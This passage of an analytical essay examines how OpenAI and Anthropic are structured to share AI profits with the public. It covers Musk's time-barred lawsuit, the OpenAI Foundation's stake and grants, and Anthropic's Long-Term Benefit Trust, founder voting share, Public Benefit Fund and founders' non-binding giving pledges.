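Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued to enforce its original promises. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit mission and had profited from doing so. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, he also argued that Microsoft had aided the breach with a $10 billion investment in 2023 that led OpenAI to remove its capped-profit structure.

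After three weeks of testimony in May 2026, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as outside the three-year limit. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had made a binding charitable promise, and whether it broke one. It does show how hard it can be for a supporter like Musk to know when to sue. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over several years, and a supporter who waits until the harm is obvious may find that the time limit began to run at an earlier stage. Before trial, the judge had refused to dismiss the case as too late because Musk's version of events, if true, meant he had sued in time, so the question was at least arguable. A limit of the same length would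 help shield the Windfall Clause from hostile stockholders, but here it protected a company accused of breaking its promise.

### What the Foundation owns and gives

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Those rights are probably the warrant, and if so, the $26.8 billion is the first public indication of its value.

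The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the Foundation owned 26% beforehand and bought no new shares, its holding became:

26% × $730 billion ÷ $840 billion ≈ 22.6%

The Foundation's stake would be worth about $190 billion, which is consistent with Not For Private Gain's estimate of close to $200 billion in September. New investment reduced the Foundation's share of any future windfall even as its stake rose in value.

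The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little compared with what it holds. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings, though it had held the new stake for only two months. Nearly all of that was the $40.5 million for 208 American nonprofits reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026), published in October, announced another $50 million for 163 community organisations. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but it gave no timetable when it announced this.

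Not For Private Gain compares the $1 billion with the 5% of assets that private foundations generally have to spend each year, which here would be about $10 billion. That rule doesn't bind the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. The nonprofit therefore owns a very large asset with no fixed date for when the public will benefit from it. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since the Foundation would miss any later gains on shares it sells now. But OpenAI justified the new structure partly by the resources it would provide before AGI arrives, and Altman has said he expects an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

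A stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to turn shares into grants. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and by September press reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing would also lower the threshold for suits over the balancing requirement to $2 million. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers will survive the listing. Under the memorandum, those powers last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

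## Anthropic's charter, trust and giving pledges

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent like the OpenAI Foundation, so the attorneys general had no charity's stake to protect when it listed on the stock market. The company relies on a group of trustees and its seven co-founders to keep it to its mission, and it has made its promises about money separately.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the structure. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, and the offering closed on 20 November. The company raised about $91.6 billion from new shares at $83 each, plus $26 billion from seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). At that share price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

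### A purpose without a sum

The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording is broad enough to justify a very large donation, but it doesn't mention profits, recipients or dates. Anthropic treats its ordinary work as the main way it serves this purpose. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company lists safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, and notes that these also have commercial value.

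*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) points out that a public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure it. Donations would be the easiest part of the mission to measure, but Anthropic's stated purpose sets no figure for them.

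Since the listing, stockholders have needed only about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million at the offering price, to sue over the balancing requirement. But they would have no promised amount to cite.

### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company valued the latitude PBC status gives directors but didn't think it was enough for the challenges it expected from transformative AI. Anthropic therefore set up the trust to influence who the directors are. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

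The trust acts through a single Class T share. Four of its five trustee seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

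Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that they serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

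Press reports often say that the trust picks four of the seven directors. Ortutay's account for the Associated Press is more precise:

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
| 3 | Stockholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |

The trust also needs the committee's consent to remove the director in its fourth seat, and the founders will probably control the committee. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq would normally require an independent committee but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

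Suppose Anthropic earned a windfall, and the trustees wanted to give much of it away but the founders did not. The trust could appoint three directors who favoured the gift, and the founders three who opposed it. The seventh director would decide, and the trust could not replace that person without the committee's agreement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, likewise told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority" of it.

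The trust may have had more control over the board before the offering. As loops described the structure in early October, the trust elected four directors, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected one director. That account mentions no committee with a say over the fourth trust seat, although an unpublished voting agreement may have limited the trust's choices.

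Under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can also block major decisions. The pre-offering charter, as loops reads it, gave the trust only advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors could try to stop them. Such notice would be a useful safeguard against losing control of the technology, but it would not help the trust obtain money for the public.

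### Who can overrule the trustees

Before the offering, outsiders could not read the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under unpublished terms. The charter in force in early October let stockholders convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

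The S-1 revealed more about how Anthropic divides power among its classes of stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits.

If Mowshowitz is right, the offering strengthened the trust against outside investors, who might have the most to gain from stopping a large giveaway. The trust is still vulnerable to people inside the company, who also own ordinary stock and would bear part of the cost. Stokel-Walker says several parties would have to agree to any change in the structure, so overruling the trust should at least be difficult.

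Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. If the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. But those provisions do not entitle anyone to a payment.

### The founders' 50.1%

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they own together. The share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that percentage. If no majority of the founders in that company agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of Class A stock, the kind the public can buy.

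The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, so five founders would have to leave before public stockholders gained a real say over the three seats open to them. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it.

The founders' votes make it harder for investors to remove the public benefit from Anthropic's charter, because public stockholders can't reach a majority without them. The founders have enough votes to approve the change alone, unless the charter requires more than a majority, but the board would have to propose it first. The three directors elected with the founders' votes couldn't do that without the support of at least one director whom the trust had chosen or nominated.

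This arrangement protects the mission better from investors than from the founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have gone. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Good governance may matter more than technical knowledge of AI for sharing profits, but even skilled trustees would not give the public a right to the money.

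### Votes without profits

Neither the Class T share nor the Class F share has any economic rights, so if Anthropic paid $100 billion in dividends, the trust would receive nothing to pass on to the public. If OpenAI paid the same amount, the OpenAI Foundation would receive about $22.6 billion, based on the 22.6% holding estimated above. Anthropic's trustees should still be more willing than most people to support a large gift, because they have no shares to lose money on.

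There is a reasonable case for relying on well-chosen directors. The Windfall Function depends on a single company's profits, so it would pay nothing if AI put millions of people out of work while competition kept every developer's profits low. Mission-minded directors could still respond to the job losses. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing labour market disruption, and says the problem may need bolder approaches.

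However, the freedom that lets directors respond to unforeseen events also lets them do very little. Kreps thinks the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. A commitment to share money is even harder to keep, because every dollar given away is one that stockholders could have had, while safety work may win customers. A minimum payment in the charter would still let directors give more, but Anthropic has left both the amount and the timing to its board.

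### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced its largest corporate commitment, a pledge to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Lichtenberg reports that it had put in 846.8 million Class N shares by the time of the S-1. These shares have the same economic rights as Class A stock but, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, generally have no votes. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

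Anthropic would have owed nothing under the Windfall Clause so far. The clause's lowest threshold was already about $85 billion in yearly profit in 2018, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. An early transfer of stock can therefore set aside a very large sum long before a profit-based formula applies.

But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have moved from the parent company to its subsidiary and the public doesn't own them yet. Other stockholders bear the cost only when the fund gives shares away or sells them to pay for grants. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could shift between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It gave no timetable for grants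 when it announced the fund.

As the sole owner, Anthropic could probably change the fund's plans or take the shares back, unless the subsidiary's agreement prevents it. Delaware lets companies write strong restrictions into such agreements, so Anthropic could make the commitment much firmer by giving an independent charity the right to enforce it. Without such a term, nobody outside the company has a clear right to make the fund pay. A stockholder could sue over the balancing requirement, but the board could answer that it was waiting for a better opportunity to give.

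The fund's stake has probably fallen since the S-1, from about 5% of the company to about 4.6% if nothing else changed. The fund held 846.8 million of roughly 17 billion shares, and the offering and private placement added another 1.4 billion.

The fund can also grow. The announcement allows the board to add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. This resembles the rising rates of the Windfall Function, but the size of the increase depends on whether each 50% step is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If the board made every permitted addition and the company issued no other shares, the fund would own:

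| Company's value compared with the baseline | Steps measured from the baseline | Steps measured from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, for example, a tenfold rise would make the fund worth about $6.2 trillion on the first reading and $2.3 trillion on the second. But the board decides whether to make each addition, so it could stop at 5%.

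### The founders' 80% pledges

The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to philanthropy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, outlined the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and it also appears in the S-1. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) cites the Associated Press's estimate that the pledged stock was worth $112 billion at the offering price.

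The founders have pledged more than the Public Benefit Fund owns, but the commitment is weaker. The S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

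The pledges do not bind Anthropic, since they concern the founders' personal property. The legal doctrine that sometimes makes a promise to a charity binding is unlikely to bind the founders either, because they have named no charity and have said they can change their minds. A charity would have a much stronger claim if a founder signed an agreement with it, and it would not need a claim once the gift was complete.

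Some stock may already belong to charities. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, though this alone doesn't show who donated the shares. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that one founder would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. He didn't name the founder, and it is unclear whether the gift would count towards the 80%.

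Each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering and kept roughly 240 million shares. They face restrictions on selling more for up to a year, which gives them an ordinary reason to wait before selling stock to fund grants. The restrictions don't stop them from naming recipients or signing binding agreements now.

The special voting share removes another reason for founders to delay giving. Founders usually lose votes when they give away stock, but an Anthropic founder can remain in the company that controls the Class F share by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they had at the offering. If all seven kept their pledges, they would own a little under 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes on most matters. With smaller holdings, they would lose less money if the company shared a windfall and might be more willing to support doing so, but the same small group would still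 decide.

Employees may start giving sooner. About half take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares at up to three for one. Faisal cites TechCrunch's estimate, based on a share price of $95, that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic would add $53 billion in matches. Those shares can start being transferred in spring 2027.
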